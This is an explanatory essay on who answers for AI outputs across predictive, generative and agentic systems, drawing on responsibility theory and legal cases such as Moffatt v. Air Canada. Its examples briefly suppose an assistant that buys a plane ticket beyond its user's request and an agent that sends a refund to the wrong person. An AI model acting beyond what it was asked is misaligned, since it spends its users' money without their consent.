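# Who is responsible for what AI does: traditional, generative and agentic systems compared

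## What it means to attribute responsibility for an AI system's output

Attributing responsibility for the output of an artificial intelligence (AI) system means deciding which person, organisation or component answers for it, and on what grounds. The question arises mostly when something has gone wrong, such as when a bank's software rejects a creditworthy borrower or an automated assistant deletes files that its owner wanted to keep. The software itself cannot apologise or pay compensation. One company may have built the system, another may have deployed it, and someone else may have typed the request.

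"Responsible" has several meanings, and an account of who is responsible for an AI system's output could hold for one meaning and fail for another. According to a common account, responsibility is clear for traditional AI, such as credit scoring, shared among several parties for generative AI, such as chatbots, and hard to assign to anyone for AI agents, which carry out tasks through other software. This account may be right, but it cannot be tested until it specifies which meaning it uses.

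### Four questions in one word

"The manager is responsible for the refund" can mean that the manager caused it, that refunds are the manager's job, that the manager deserves blame for it or that the manager owes the money. In *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023) draw on a scheme from the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart to sort these meanings into causal responsibility, role-responsibility (the tasks and duties that come with a position), moral responsibility and legal liability. After a harmful result, three of these become the questions of what caused it, who is to blame and who must pay. Role-responsibility helps answer them, because people can only neglect duties they had. Research on public administration adds the question of who must explain what happened.

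Cause is the broadest of the four. Porter and colleagues use the NESS ("necessary element of a sufficient set") test, under which a condition *c* is a cause if it belongs to a set of conditions that was sufficient for the result and would not have been sufficient without *c*. An accident usually has several causes by this test, and the test does not rank them. Storms, database errors and the output of an AI system can all be causes. Porter and colleagues accept only that an AI system can be a cause and can have tasks. No legal system recognises AI systems as legal persons, so they cannot owe duties or debts. On this view, they are also not moral agents, because they cannot choose to act otherwise than they do.

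A person is to blame for an outcome only if they were a cause of it, had a practical chance to act differently, could have foreseen the consequences, and fell short of a duty or of the care that people owe one another. Machine learning mainly makes the conditions of foresight and control harder to meet, because developers train a system on data without writing out in full how it should reach its outputs. Philosophers speak of a responsibility gap when a harmful result looks like someone's doing but nobody meets the conditions for blame.

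People easily slip from asking what caused a harm to asking who is to blame for it. Porter and colleagues report that NHS England has advised investigators of patient-safety incidents to avoid the word "cause" because of its association with blame. They think this worry is overdone, as long as people remember that causing a harm is only one of the conditions for being at fault.

The law determines who must pay for harm. In negligence, the most commonly used civil wrong in common-law countries, a claimant must show that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, that the breach caused the harm, and that the duty covered that kind of harm. Other rules require less, since strict product liability does not depend on carelessness and vicarious liability makes an employer pay for an employee's wrongs. *What's my role?* (2024), a related work on safety-critical systems, concludes that someone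 can therefore be vicariously liable without having contributed to the harm. Porter and colleagues, by contrast, list causation as a necessary condition of liability. The two positions are compatible if the law requires that somebody's conduct caused the harm but does not always make that person pay.

Most writers on AI borrow their account of the duty to explain from Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, a 2007 article about the European Union. The article defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor "may face consequences". A forum can be a person, such as a superior or a journalist, or a body, such as a court, a parliament or an audit office.

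Bovens includes the last clause deliberately, because an actor who faces no possible consequences is merely handing over information. The consequences can be informal and can come from someone other than the forum. An ombudsman, for example, often has no power to punish but still obtains redress. Openness alone is not enough either, since documents can be on a website without anyone in particular examining them. A company that publishes a long description of its AI model has helped a future forum but has not yet accounted to one.

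Forums also face what Bovens calls the problem of many hands, in which outsiders cannot tell who in an organisation contributed what. A forum can hold to account the organisation as a whole, the person at the top, any member it chooses, or each individual in proportion to their part. Bovens considers the last option the most morally adequate. Courts and regulators often choose the first, which spares them from working out who did what. This is one reason they can quickly name a company that must explain an output even when they cannot quickly establish who is to blame for it.

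### Developer, deployer and user

Responsibility should depend partly on who controls what. *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, a 2023 OpenAI white paper by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, names three main parties. The developer builds the model and so broadly sets what it can do and how it tends to behave. The deployer builds and runs the system around the model, which includes writing the standing instructions, connecting the model to other software and giving people an interface. The user starts a session and sets its goal.

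A firm can hold two of these roles or share one with another firm. In the white paper's example, a small company builds a scheduling assistant on OpenAI's service. OpenAI is the developer, and it is also a deployer alongside the small company because it runs the infrastructure. If the company trains the model further on its own data, it takes on part of the developer's role. The vocabulary also varies. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith, 2026), which sets out how Anthropic wants its models to behave, uses "operators" for deployers, the companies that build on those models. Elsewhere an operator is the person or organisation whose account or machine runs a particular agent. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's technology regulator, IMDA, adds other parties to the chain, including suppliers of the tools that connect an agent to outside systems.

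Shavit and colleagues give an example in which the developer, deployer and user of an AI system could each blame the others. A user asks an AI assistant to buy the supplies for a Japanese cheesecake. The assistant buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan, and the user notices too late for a refund. The developer could have made the model more reliable, the deployer could have required approval before any purchase, and the user could have withheld permission to buy things. The airline could also have insisted that a human confirm the sale. Each of them could have prevented the purchase, so causation alone doesn't determine who is responsible. Shavit and colleagues propose that society agree beforehand on what a prudent developer, deployer and user should do, and then ask who departed from it. This bases responsibility on duties rather than causes, so it works only as well as the agreed duties.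 Those duties would also have to vary with the setting. Shavit and colleagues suggest that for an agent that makes medical diagnoses, more responsibility may fall on the user when the user is a hospital doctor, and more on the deployer when the product is a consumer app.

### Three kinds of AI

For questions of responsibility, the useful distinction among the kinds of AI is what a person does between the system's output and its effect on the world.

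Traditional AI covers rule-based systems and predictive models that return a score, a class or a decision for a fixed task. The organisation using such a system decides in advance what each output will lead to, and then either an employee acts on the output or other software applies the fixed consequence. Generative AI produces text, images or code in reply to a prompt, and a person then uses the result or ignores it. Agentic AI pursues a goal over several steps, using tools that let it, for example, change a database or make a payment, so its output can take effect without anyone having to act on it. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (Raji and Bashir, 2026) gives the example of a trip, where generative AI can draw up the itinerary, while agentic AI also makes the bookings.

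*Emergence of Agentic AI*, a review of the field by Haque, Ridoy and colleagues (2026), also compares human involvement across types of AI. According to its tables, a human takes part "for each run" of traditional AI, reviews the outputs of generative AI, steps in for each new task of a single AI agent, and handles only the exceptions in a coordinated network of agents. (Haque and colleagues use the name "agentic AI" only for such networks, but a single agent that acts through tools also fits the definition above.) The entry for traditional AI is doubtful, because a bank's fraud filter can block a card payment with no employee looking at it. The reliable sign of traditional AI is that people fixed the possible consequences beforehand, whether or not anyone watches each run.

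The categories overlap. Most current agents contain a generative model, usually a language model, which is a program trained on text to produce text, though IMDA notes that some agents run on fixed rules. The same model can answer questions in a chat window and, with a payment tool attached, spend money. Shavit and colleagues see no clear line and treat "agenticness" as a matter of degree. It rises with the complexity of the goal and the environment, the system's ability to adapt, and how far it runs unsupervised. IMDA describes four levels of human supervision, from a person who directs and approves every step to one who only observes and may audit the actions afterwards. At the first level, the person has roughly the same role as someone reading a chatbot's answer.

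Generative systems can also be mistaken for agentic ones. An assistant that summarises every document dropped into a shared folder looks autonomous, but *How AI System Behavior Shapes Oversight and Risk*, an opinion piece from GovCIO Media, classifies it as generative AI because a user or an outside schedule triggers it. It is therefore safer to classify a particular use of a system than the product as a whole.

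### Where the common account comes from

Side-by-side comparisons of the three kinds are easy to find in research reviews and in publications by consultancies and software companies, but they support the account of responsibility only indirectly. Haque and colleagues fill five tables without a row for responsibility or accountability. The comparison in *From AI Technical Debt to Agentic Technical Debt* (Tukur, Adeyemo and colleagues, 2026) has no such row either. Its nearest entry describes interaction as "human-controlled" for traditional AI, "human-in-the-loop" for generative AI and multi-agent for agentic AI. Readers have to infer how responsibility differs from rows like this, or from Haque and colleagues' row on explainability, which runs from "often transparent" for traditional AI to "difficult to trace" for agentic networks. IBM's *The evolving ethics and governance landscape of agentic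 AI* infers, in general terms, that more autonomy means less human interaction and so larger risks.

The sources disagree with this account of the middle step, generative AI. The consultancy Capgemini describes early generative AI as a tool whose consequences stayed under human judgement because a person decided what to do with each answer. GovCIO Media also says the user interprets, applies or discards the output. Both descriptions place most of the responsibility on the user. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024) applies the idea of shared responsibility to agents. It argues that users and developers relate to an agent somewhat as an adult relates to a child they use to rob a bank. The child enters the bank, but the adult is responsible for the robbery because they managed it.

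Two papers defend the claim about agents more firmly. According to *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance* (2026), accountability for agents is "diffuse" because harm can build up over many steps spread across developers, platforms and deployers, and no audit of a single component can reconstruct it. Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues (2026) go further in *No One to Blame*. Starting from Bovens's definition, they argue that in some arrangements of people, systems and institutions, no actor can fill the answering role, so no amount of effort produces accountability until the arrangement changes. They base this on a literature analysis, 27 expert interviews and one worked case, which show that such arrangements are conceivable but not how common they are.

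Others see a messier but more ordinary problem. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) argues that legal duties already exist, but that lawmakers attached them to particular roles and sectors, which do not match an agent's workflow from end to end. IMDA assumes that the organisations that deploy agents, and the people who oversee them, remain accountable for what the agents do. These positions conflict less than they seem to, because some are mainly about finding the cause of an outcome and others about who has to answer for it.

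### One refund, three systems

A hypothetical case illustrates the difference. A customer wants 80 euros back for faulty headphones, and the shop's terms promise a refund to anyone who claims within 30 days.

Suppose first that the shop uses a predictive model, bought from a software firm, that estimates the probability of fraud. The shop refuses every claim that scores above 0.8. The customer is honest, claims in time, scores 0.83 and receives a standard refusal. The score and the cut-off both caused the refusal, since a score of 0.79 or a cut-off of 0.85 would have let the claim through. Blame depends on what could be foreseen. Any such cut-off will catch some honest people, so if the shop offered them no human review, it bears most of the blame. The software firm shares the blame if it hid the model's error rate or never measured it. The shop must explain itself to the customer, who can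 ask questions but has little power, and then perhaps to a court, which has much more. The shop must also pay, because the contract of sale binds it. The software firm is not a party to that contract, and the customer never used its model.

Now the shop replaces the model with a chatbot that runs on another company's language model. A customer asks how long a claim can wait, reads "60 days", claims on day 45 and is refused by a member of staff. The false answer caused the loss only because the customer relied on it and waited. The customer isn't to blame for that, having had no reason to distrust the shop's own help page. The shop could have foreseen false answers and restricted the chatbot to quoting its terms. The developer could have foreseen them too, but it didn't know about this shop's 30-day limit, so its share of the blame is smaller and harder to determine. The shop again has to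 explain what happened, though it may struggle to show why the model produced 60 instead of 30. It probably has to pay too. In February 2024 a tribunal held Air Canada to a policy that its chatbot had described incorrectly and, according to Capgemini's summary, declined to treat the chatbot as a separate entity responsible for its own statements.

In the last version the shop runs an agent that can look up orders and send money. The customer claims in time and the agent approves the refund. A lookup tool from an outside supplier then returns two customers with the same name, and the agent pays the 80 euros into the stranger's account. The ambiguous search result, the model's choice between the two records and the shop's decision to allow payments without approval all contributed to the error, and each traces back to a different company. The shop's decision can at least be judged against a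 published standard, because IMDA lists payments among the irreversible actions for which organisations should consider requiring human approval. Whether the tool supplier or the developer shares the blame depends on what the search result contained and what the model did with it. Nobody can establish that without a trace, the stored record of the agent's steps. The shop still has to explain the error, but without a trace it can say little more than that the money went to the wrong person. It also still owes the customer 80 euros. If the stranger keeps the first payment, the shop, the developer and the tool supplier have to settle who bears that loss.

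## Rule-based and predictive systems, to 2022: how clear attribution was

In the refund example, the shop with the fraud model had the fewest ways to avoid responsibility for the decision. It had chosen the cut-off and issued the refusal in its own name, and it could run the same claim through the same model and get the same score of 0.83. Much of the AI that organisations used before 2022 was similar, scoring loan applicants, flagging possible tumours or ranking job applications.

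Attribution looked clear partly because each system had a fixed task, so people could usually say what a correct output would have been. A known organisation owned the system and had decided to use it, and someone such as a loan officer or a doctor often signed the result. Anyone with access could also repeat the decision, so investigators could test what had affected it instead of arguing about it. For example, they could change only the customer's address and see whether the score changed.

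An investigator can read a rule-based system's rules as well as test its behavior. *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004), which started much of the later debate, notes that expert systems store their knowledge as explicit rules that people can inspect and correct at any time. If a program for diagnosing engine faults names the wrong part, an engineer can find the rule that led to the error and ask who wrote it. A neural network instead stores its knowledge as a large table of numerical weights, and people can only infer what it has learned by trying inputs and watching the outputs.

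The repeat test works only if the owner kept the exact version of the model that made the decision, because training a new one on the same data may not reproduce it. Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022) point out in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* that changing only the order of the training examples can produce a model that behaves differently. They cite a tumour detector whose performance varied surprisingly for this reason.

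A settled rule also divided responsibility between a machine's maker and its operator. According to Matthias, the operating manual transfers control from the maker to the operator by specifying how the device will behave. Someone who burns down their house with an ordinary candle is responsible for the fire, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes, because people don't expect candles to do that. If a technician on Earth steers a Mars vehicle into a hole during a sandstorm, with radio signals taking 20 minutes to arrive, nobody is to blame and society bears the cost.

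### Too many contributors

Doubts about such clear attribution began with government offices, well before machine learning. In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, Thompson (1980) raised the problem of many hands long before Bovens did. He rejected two of the options Bovens lists, blaming whoever is at the top and blaming the organisation as a whole, and defended personal responsibility instead. In *The Problem of Many Hands*, Thompson (2004) used conditions for blame similar to those of Porter and colleagues, with ignorance and compulsion as the excuses.

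More people meet these conditions than one might expect, if investigators describe the outcome narrowly enough. *Responsibility for Failures of Government* (Thompson, 2014) gives the example of the 2010 oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico. Perhaps no individual caused the environmental damage as a whole, but particular people failed to take the usual precautions in drilling the well. An executive who did not foresee that a particular team would skip a particular procedure can also be responsible, because some failures are common enough in organisations that any competent manager should guard against them.

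Thompson argues that even after everyone has received their proper share of blame, the harm can exceed the sum of the shares. He proposes appointing named overseers in advance to watch the organisation's structure and correct its defects. If they neglect that job, people will know whom to blame the next time harm occurs, however many others contributed. The proposal does nothing for past victims, and it involves even more people, as Thompson admits. But it shows that the problem comes partly from how organisations assign work, not only from how complicated the work is.

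Helen Nissenbaum carried the argument over to computing in a 1996 article, *Accountability in a Computerized Society*. As Cooper and colleagues, among them Nissenbaum herself, restate it, computing put up four barriers to accountability:

- Many hands: companies, separate teams of engineers, outside software and hardware all contribute to one system.
- "Bugs": developers present errors as an unavoidable feature of software, for which nobody is at fault.
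- The computer as scapegoat: people blame the machine and stop looking for the humans behind it.
- Ownership without liability: software firms claim strong property rights while their licence terms disclaim responsibility for harm.

Cooper and colleagues find that machine learning raised all of these barriers. One group frames the problem and collects the data, another picks the type of model, a third trains many versions and selects one, and a fourth monitors it in use. Any of these groups may rely on a general-purpose model trained by a large technology company, and many people will have worked on that model too. Cooper and colleagues nonetheless call tracing harm through this chain "an addressable technical challenge", and are more hopeful about it than Nguyen and colleagues are about AI agents.

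The "bug" excuse changed more. In 1996, calling an error inevitable could be just a way to avoid blame, whereas a predictive model does make errors at some rate. Cooper and colleagues imagine a skin-cancer detector with a tested accuracy of 94%. If it misses a tumour, the developers can say they expected 6% of the answers to be wrong. If it does worse than 94% in use, they can call the shortfall a bug. Both excuses present the error rate as a given, although people decided that 94% was good enough for this use and which kinds of error to tolerate.

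### Matthias's argument

Matthias's claim is stronger. Many hands make it hard to find the responsible person, but with machines that learn, he argues, there may be no such person to find. The argument runs as follows:

1. It is just to hold people responsible for something only if they had control over it, meaning that they knew the relevant facts and could freely choose among alternatives.
2. With an ordinary machine, the maker or the operator has this control, because the machine's behaviour follows from a fixed specification.
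3. A learning machine changes its own rules while it operates, so its behaviour comes partly from its surroundings.
4. Its maker cannot predict these changes or fully check them, and its operator often cannot supervise it, because it works too fast, has better information or stands where no expert is available.
5. For some of the machine's actions, therefore, nobody has enough control to be responsible.
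6. Society will not give such machines up, since simpler programs cannot do their work, and so it has to deal with the gap.

Matthias gives the example of a lift system that learns the traffic patterns of an office tower. It leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and the missed meeting costs a great deal of money. The manufacturer can reply that the system had changed its own settings since installation, that some errors are unavoidable because it learns by trial and error, and that nobody could have predicted this one.

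The weak point is the meaning of "control over it". The manufacturer could not foresee that particular wait on that floor, but it knew the lift would sometimes strand people while learning, and it could have added a rule that no call goes unanswered for more than five minutes. Thompson's point about executives applies here, since foreseeing the kind of failure is often enough for responsibility. Matthias concedes in a footnote that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without proper warning, but treats this as a separate matter, although it would be the main issue in most real disputes.

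Matthias also does not separate moral responsibility from legal liability for most of the article. This makes the conclusion look broader than it is, because strict liability does not require control over the particular event. Cooper and colleagues recommend strict liability for this reason, arguing that when many people contribute to a harm and blame is hard to assign, whoever is best placed to prevent the harm should bear the cost, not the victim.

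The premise that systems learn in operation is also false for many predictive systems. A fraud model that a firm trains once and then freezes will treat the same claim the same way next month. Its weights may be unreadable, but it is still the model its maker tested. For such a system the argument has to rest on opacity alone, which is a weak excuse for someone who chose an opaque model when a readable one was available.

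Other philosophers have disputed the idea that the machine acts alone. In *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems*, Nyholm (2017) accepts that automated cars and military robots have a fairly sophisticated form of agency, but describes it as part of a collaboration in which humans start, supervise and manage what the machine does. This leaves much less room for a responsibility gap, because a human is in charge. One can reach a similar conclusion without calling the machine a partner, since people ordinarily answer for the instruments they use. Both arguments are most convincing where humans actually supervise the machine, and less so for another of Matthias's examples, a cancer-diagnosis system for rural areas that have no pathologist to check it. The problem of many hands also returns when several humans manage one machine.

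Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, argue that the responsibility gap is actually four gaps. Matthias described one of these, the culpability gap, in which nobody deserves blame. A moral accountability gap exists when people cannot explain their decisions to one another, as when a doctor cannot tell a patient the reasons for a diagnosis. A public accountability gap exists when an agency's real discretion moves to private contractors whose work citizens cannot examine. An active responsibility gap, which concerns the future, exists when engineers or managers do not see preventing harm as their job, or are not able or motivated to do it.

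This division explains why the argument about traditional AI so often repeated itself. A court can close one gap by ordering a company to pay, yet still leave the patient without an explanation. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci also argue that bureaucracies and corporations had already produced the culpability gap for decades, and that machine learning made it worse by adding opacity. They warn against expecting any single remedy, such as explainable models or stricter liability, to close all four gaps.

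### The nearest human

When responsibility for a failure is hard to assign, people often assign it anyway. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) examines who takes the blame. A car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. In a moral crumple zone, the human operator protects the technology's reputation by taking the blame for a failure they had limited control over.

At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in March 1979, a relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the steam generator tank. Operators read a misleading gauge, concluded that there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. More than a third of the core melted. Within two weeks the *Los Angeles Times* ran a headline blaming the accident mainly on human error. It emerged later that managers had not fixed a recurring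 filter problem and had told workers to test the valves in a way that cut corners.

The 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447, which killed 228 people, shows how automation can make its operators more likely to fail. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and a junior pilot raised the nose when recovery required lowering it. The plane's angle to the airflow became so extreme that the computer rejected the reading and the stall warning stopped. Whenever a pilot lowered the nose, as he should have, the reading became valid and the warning started again. News reports concentrated on the crew, but Airbus already knew that these sensors could ice up and had begun replacing them, though it had not yet reached this aircraft.

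Elish does not claim that the operators did nothing wrong, or that every automated system produces a crumple zone. The counterexample is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave massive overdoses in six known accidents in the 1980s. The manufacturer got the blame. The technicians' only sign of the malfunction was patients' reports of pain, and the story became public only after months of investigation. Operators seem most likely to be blamed when an accident becomes famous immediately and someone was at the controls. The evidence is a few well-chosen cases and mostly American press coverage, so it shows how the pattern arises but not how common it is.

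Nissenbaum worried that people would blame the computer, but Elish found that they blamed its human operator. Either way, people overlook the designers and managers. According to an article on AIhub, the operator also prevents most failures by quietly correcting the system, and the AI gets the credit. Anyone who looks only at the accident record will therefore underestimate how much the system depended on its operator.

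### Uber, Tesla and Workday

On 18 March 2018 an Uber test car in self-driving mode struck and killed a woman who was walking her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. A safety driver sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. According to the National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary report, as summarised by Elish, the software failed to recognise the victim as a pedestrian. In self-driving mode, Uber's system disabled the Volvo's own safety features, which would probably have stopped the car in time. Video showed the driver looking down shortly before the impact, and police suspected that she had been streaming a television programme.

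Within days, the local police chief suggested that Uber was probably not at fault and that the driver might face charges. Prosecutors announced in 2019 that they had found no basis for criminal charges against the company. In 2020 they charged the driver with negligent homicide, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received probation.

Matthias's argument explains little here, because the risk was foreseeable and people had decided to disable the braking and rely on one person to watch a car that mostly drove itself. Research on aviation had long shown that attention drops as automation increases and that people are bad at taking over at the last moment. Google's car project had dropped such hand-offs because it could not make them work. Elish's account fits much better, though not perfectly. If the driver was watching television, she neglected her only duty and was partly to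 blame. But it looks wrong that nobody else was held criminally responsible.

Tesla built the same division of labour into a consumer product. In 2015 its chief executive, Elon Musk, said its steering software was almost good enough for drivers to take their hands off the wheel, but that they could not abdicate responsibility. In Tesla's Autopilot accidents, Cooper and colleagues see a new version of scapegoating, in which a company blames misuse for what may be the result of a misleading interface or unclear instructions.

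In 2025, a jury split responsibility for an Autopilot crash by percentage between the driver and Tesla, rather than assigning all of it to one of them. A civil court can do this because it decides how to share a loss, while a criminal court has to decide whether a particular defendant is guilty. The percentages do not measure moral blame. Thompson makes the related point that one official can be more responsible than another without their degrees of fault matching shares of compensation. Still, the verdict counts against the idea that shared control leaves a court with nobody to hold responsible, and against the assumption that the driver must bear all the responsibility.

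*Mobley v. Workday* shows that it can also be disputed which company is responsible for a system's decisions. Workday sells software that employers use to screen job applications. Derek Mobley, who had applied unsuccessfully for more than a hundred jobs through its platform, sued Workday, alleging that its tools discriminated by race, age and disability. Workday replied that it was not the employer. In July 2024 a federal court in California let the case go forward on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent, because they had allegedly handed over to it their traditional task of rejecting candidates. ("Agent" here means someone who acts on another's behalf, not an AI agent.) The court did not decide whether the tools had discriminated.

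The theory matters because a rejected applicant normally sees only the employer. Each employer can say that it relied on the vendor's product, and the vendor can say that each employer made its own decision. Both excuses are weaker if the vendor is the employers' agent. The employers still have a duty not to discriminate when they delegate a task, so they and the vendor may both be responsible, even for a tool that only sorts applications.

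### What the paperwork recorded

Between 2018 and 2020, researchers proposed several kinds of document to make predictive systems easier to examine. Timnit Gebru and colleagues suggested that every dataset should come with a datasheet explaining why and how people collected the data, what it contains, how they cleaned and labelled it, which uses suit it and who maintains it. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed model cards, which give a trained model's intended uses, the data used to test it and its performance, broken down by group where that matters. A card can show, for example, that a face classifier makes more errors on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men.

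An internal audit follows the development process instead of describing the product. In the version Inioluwa Deborah Raji and colleagues set out in 2020, a company's own auditors define the scope, map the people involved, collect the design documents, test the system and weigh the risks before launch. Of the three, this comes closest to recording who decided what. It is also the one outsiders are least likely to see, because the company controls both the audit and its publication.

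Cooper and colleagues group such practices under standards of care, which give people a baseline for judging whether a developer departed from good practice. A stated intended use is especially helpful. If a model card says that nobody has tested the model on children and a hospital uses it on children, the hospital cannot claim it didn't know. The developer shares the blame if the card leaves the intended use vague. Cooper and colleagues want audits at each stage of development, since one audit of the finished system may reveal a bias but not the stage that introduced it. They also stress that standards of care do not guarantee accountability, and note that vendors have cited trade secrets to refuse outside auditors access.

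The documents also describe a model in general, while disputes are about particular decisions. For the customer whose refund claim scored 0.83, a model card could show how often the fraud model flags honest people. A datasheet could show that the people who labelled past claims as fraudulent were guessing. An internal audit might prove that the software firm knew about both problems before it sold the model. None of these documents would show who at the shop set the cut-off at 0.8, whether anyone there had read the card, or which version of the model was running that day. The shop would have needed to keep its own records of those facts.

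## Generative AI, from 2022: responsibility shared by developer, deployer and user

Nobody at the shop with the chatbot decided that customers have 60 days to claim. The language model produced that number while writing an answer, using material from several parties. Better records therefore couldn't have shown who chose it, as they could have for the 0.8 cut-off at the shop with the fraud model. Chatbots of this kind spread quickly after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and courts soon had to decide who was responsible for their mistakes.

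### How one answer comes to have several authors

A developer trains a language model on a huge collection of text to predict the next word fragment, then adjusts it using examples and ratings of good answers. This training determines what the model tends to write, but not its exact answer to a particular user. The deployer adds standing instructions and often connects the model to its own documents. Software searches these documents for passages that resemble the user's question and adds them to the model's input along with the question. The model then writes the answer one fragment at a time, usually choosing each with some randomness. The user reads the answer and decides whether to rely on it.

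A German case shows how hard these contributions are to separate. DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) describes a suit against Aesthetify, a beauty-treatment company run by two doctors. In April 2025 someone asked the chatbot on the company's website whether the two were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery. The chatbot said they were, although neither had completed specialist training. The company said that an outside contractor had built the chatbot and had given it only the company's web pages, which contained no such claim. It argued that nobody could establish whether the wording of the question, bad training data, missing safeguards or some combination had caused the answer.

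New York City's chatbot for business owners, MyCity, gave wrong answers on a larger scale. *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* (Farrar, 2026) lists some of them: employers could take a cut of their workers' tips or fire someone for reporting sexual harassment, and restaurants could serve cheese that a rat had nibbled. Nobody at City Hall had written these answers or programmed the chatbot to give them.

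The city was still responsible, because it chose to let a language model answer legal questions in its own words when it could have limited the chatbot to quoting official guidance. By 2024 it was widely known that such models invent facts, so the city could foresee this kind of error even if it could not foresee the specific answer about the rat. The Harvard researchers whom Farrar interviewed also regard MyCity as an easy case, a low-risk system with a clear owner that has to fix mistakes and compensate anyone harmed. An employer who acts on the advice is in a more awkward position, because a restaurant that kept its waiters' tips would presumably still owe them the money, even if the chatbot looked official.

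Generated answers are also harder to reproduce than scores. Google generates a new AI summary for each search, and LG Berlin II (2026), a regional court in Berlin, noted that the answers cannot be reliably repeated. An investigator who repeats the search later may get a correct answer, which proves little about the earlier one. The injured person's screenshot may therefore be the best evidence available.

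### What editing and checking change

Suppose an employee of the shop asks a chatbot to draft a reply to a customer, and the draft gives 60 days instead of 30. If she sends it unread, the error came from the model but she was careless. If she edits the tone but not the number, she is more to blame, because she had the error in front of her. If she looks up the terms and finds an old page that also gives 60 days, she has done what anyone could expect, and much of the blame falls on whoever left that page online. If the draft gave 30 days correctly and she changed it to 60 from memory, the developer has no part in the error.

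So a person's share of responsibility depends on whether they had a realistic chance to catch the error and a reason to look for it. The employee has both, but the customer who relied on the shop's help page had neither.

Users can also find it hard to confirm even a correct answer by following its links. According to The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026), the startup Oumi found that 91% of the answers in Google's AI summaries were correct, but that the linked sources did not support 56% of those correct answers.

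Users can also contribute to an error by the way they ask a question. Someone who pushes a chatbot into making a false statement and then publishes it deserves most of the blame. The questions in the Aesthetify case were neutral, so the court did not decide whether a company is responsible for replies that a user provokes with leading questions.

### Three meanings of "shared"

"Shared" responsibility for generative AI could mean any of three arrangements, with quite different results for the injured person. For example, a false answer might cost a customer 1,000 euros, and a court might find the deployer 70% and the developer 30% at fault.

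If each party is liable only for its own fault, the customer has to recover 700 euros from the deployer and 300 from the developer. If the developer is bankrupt or out of reach abroad, the customer loses the 300. Under joint and several liability, each company is liable for the whole amount, so the customer can collect all 1,000 euros from either one. The company that pays can then try to recover the other's share, so the deployer bears the risk that the developer is bankrupt.

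The third arrangement is a contract that moves the cost regardless of who was at fault. In its consumer terms, OpenAI has told users to check output before relying on it and has capped what it owes them at 100 dollars or a year's fees, whichever is greater. An indemnity usually moves the cost from the customer to the company. In 2023 Microsoft promised to defend business customers against copyright claims over the output of its Copilot assistants and to pay any resulting judgment, as long as the customers had left its safety filters on. Both kinds of clause continue the practice Nissenbaum described in 1996, in which software firms decide by contract how much risk they keep.

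Contracts bind only the people who agree to them, and someone falsely described as a fraudster in a chatbot's output has usually not accepted any terms. Jeffery Battle was one exception. He sued Microsoft because its Bing search engine had mixed him up with a convicted man of nearly the same name. In 2024, a federal court in Maryland sent the dispute to private arbitration because Battle was a Microsoft user and had accepted the company's terms.

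### Moffatt v. Air Canada

The best-known chatbot case began in November 2022, when Jake Moffatt's grandmother died and he looked for a flight on Air Canada's website. According to the site's chatbot, he could travel first and claim the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days. Its answer linked to the actual policy, which ruled out claims after travel. Moffatt flew and applied for the reduced fare, but Air Canada refused his claim. Business Law Today reports that the airline admitted the chatbot had used "misleading words" but argued that he could have found the right information elsewhere on the site.

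Air Canada also argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal, which handles small claims in British Columbia, said this "in effect" treated the chatbot as "a separate legal entity", and called it "a remarkable submission". The phrase "a separate legal entity" is the tribunal's reading of the argument, although *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026) presents it as the airline's own claim. The tribunal rejected the argument because the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website, and the airline was responsible for everything on it.

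According to the law firm Lerners, the tribunal made five findings that together establish negligent misrepresentation: Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care, its statement was misleading, it made the statement negligently, Moffatt relied on it, and he lost money as a result. The tribunal assigned Moffatt no share of the responsibility. The airline was in effect accusing him of not checking, which could have counted against him on the question of reliance, but the tribunal saw no reason why a customer should know that one part of a website is more accurate than another. It awarded him 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, according to the lawyer Kirsten Thompson (2024) in *Airline ordered to compensate a B.C. man*.

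The case is a weaker precedent for generative AI than its fame suggests. Steve Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, a message to a mailing list for law academics, called it a low-level decision with a rather superficial analysis. Air Canada did not tell the tribunal how its chatbot worked, but Moffatt used it around the time ChatGPT first appeared, so it may well have been an older, scripted kind. Barry Sookman's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) treats the decision as a small step from earlier law on pre-programmed tools. The tribunal also did not have to consider the responsibility of any outside developer, because Moffatt had sued only the airline.

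The Aesthetify decision goes further. On 12 May 2026 the Higher Regional Court of Hamm held the company liable under unfair-competition law and ordered it to stop making the false claims. The court considered the chatbot a technical means that the company used to talk to patients and over which it had enough control. The company had shown this control after the complaint by quickly adding an instruction to answer neutrally on the subject and a filter that blocked the German word for a medical specialist. It was liable even though no human had decided on the particular answer. Germany's Federal Court of Justice had already ruled in 2021 that a program that assembles contracts by itself acts for the business that offers it. The company also had to answer for the contractor that had built the chatbot.

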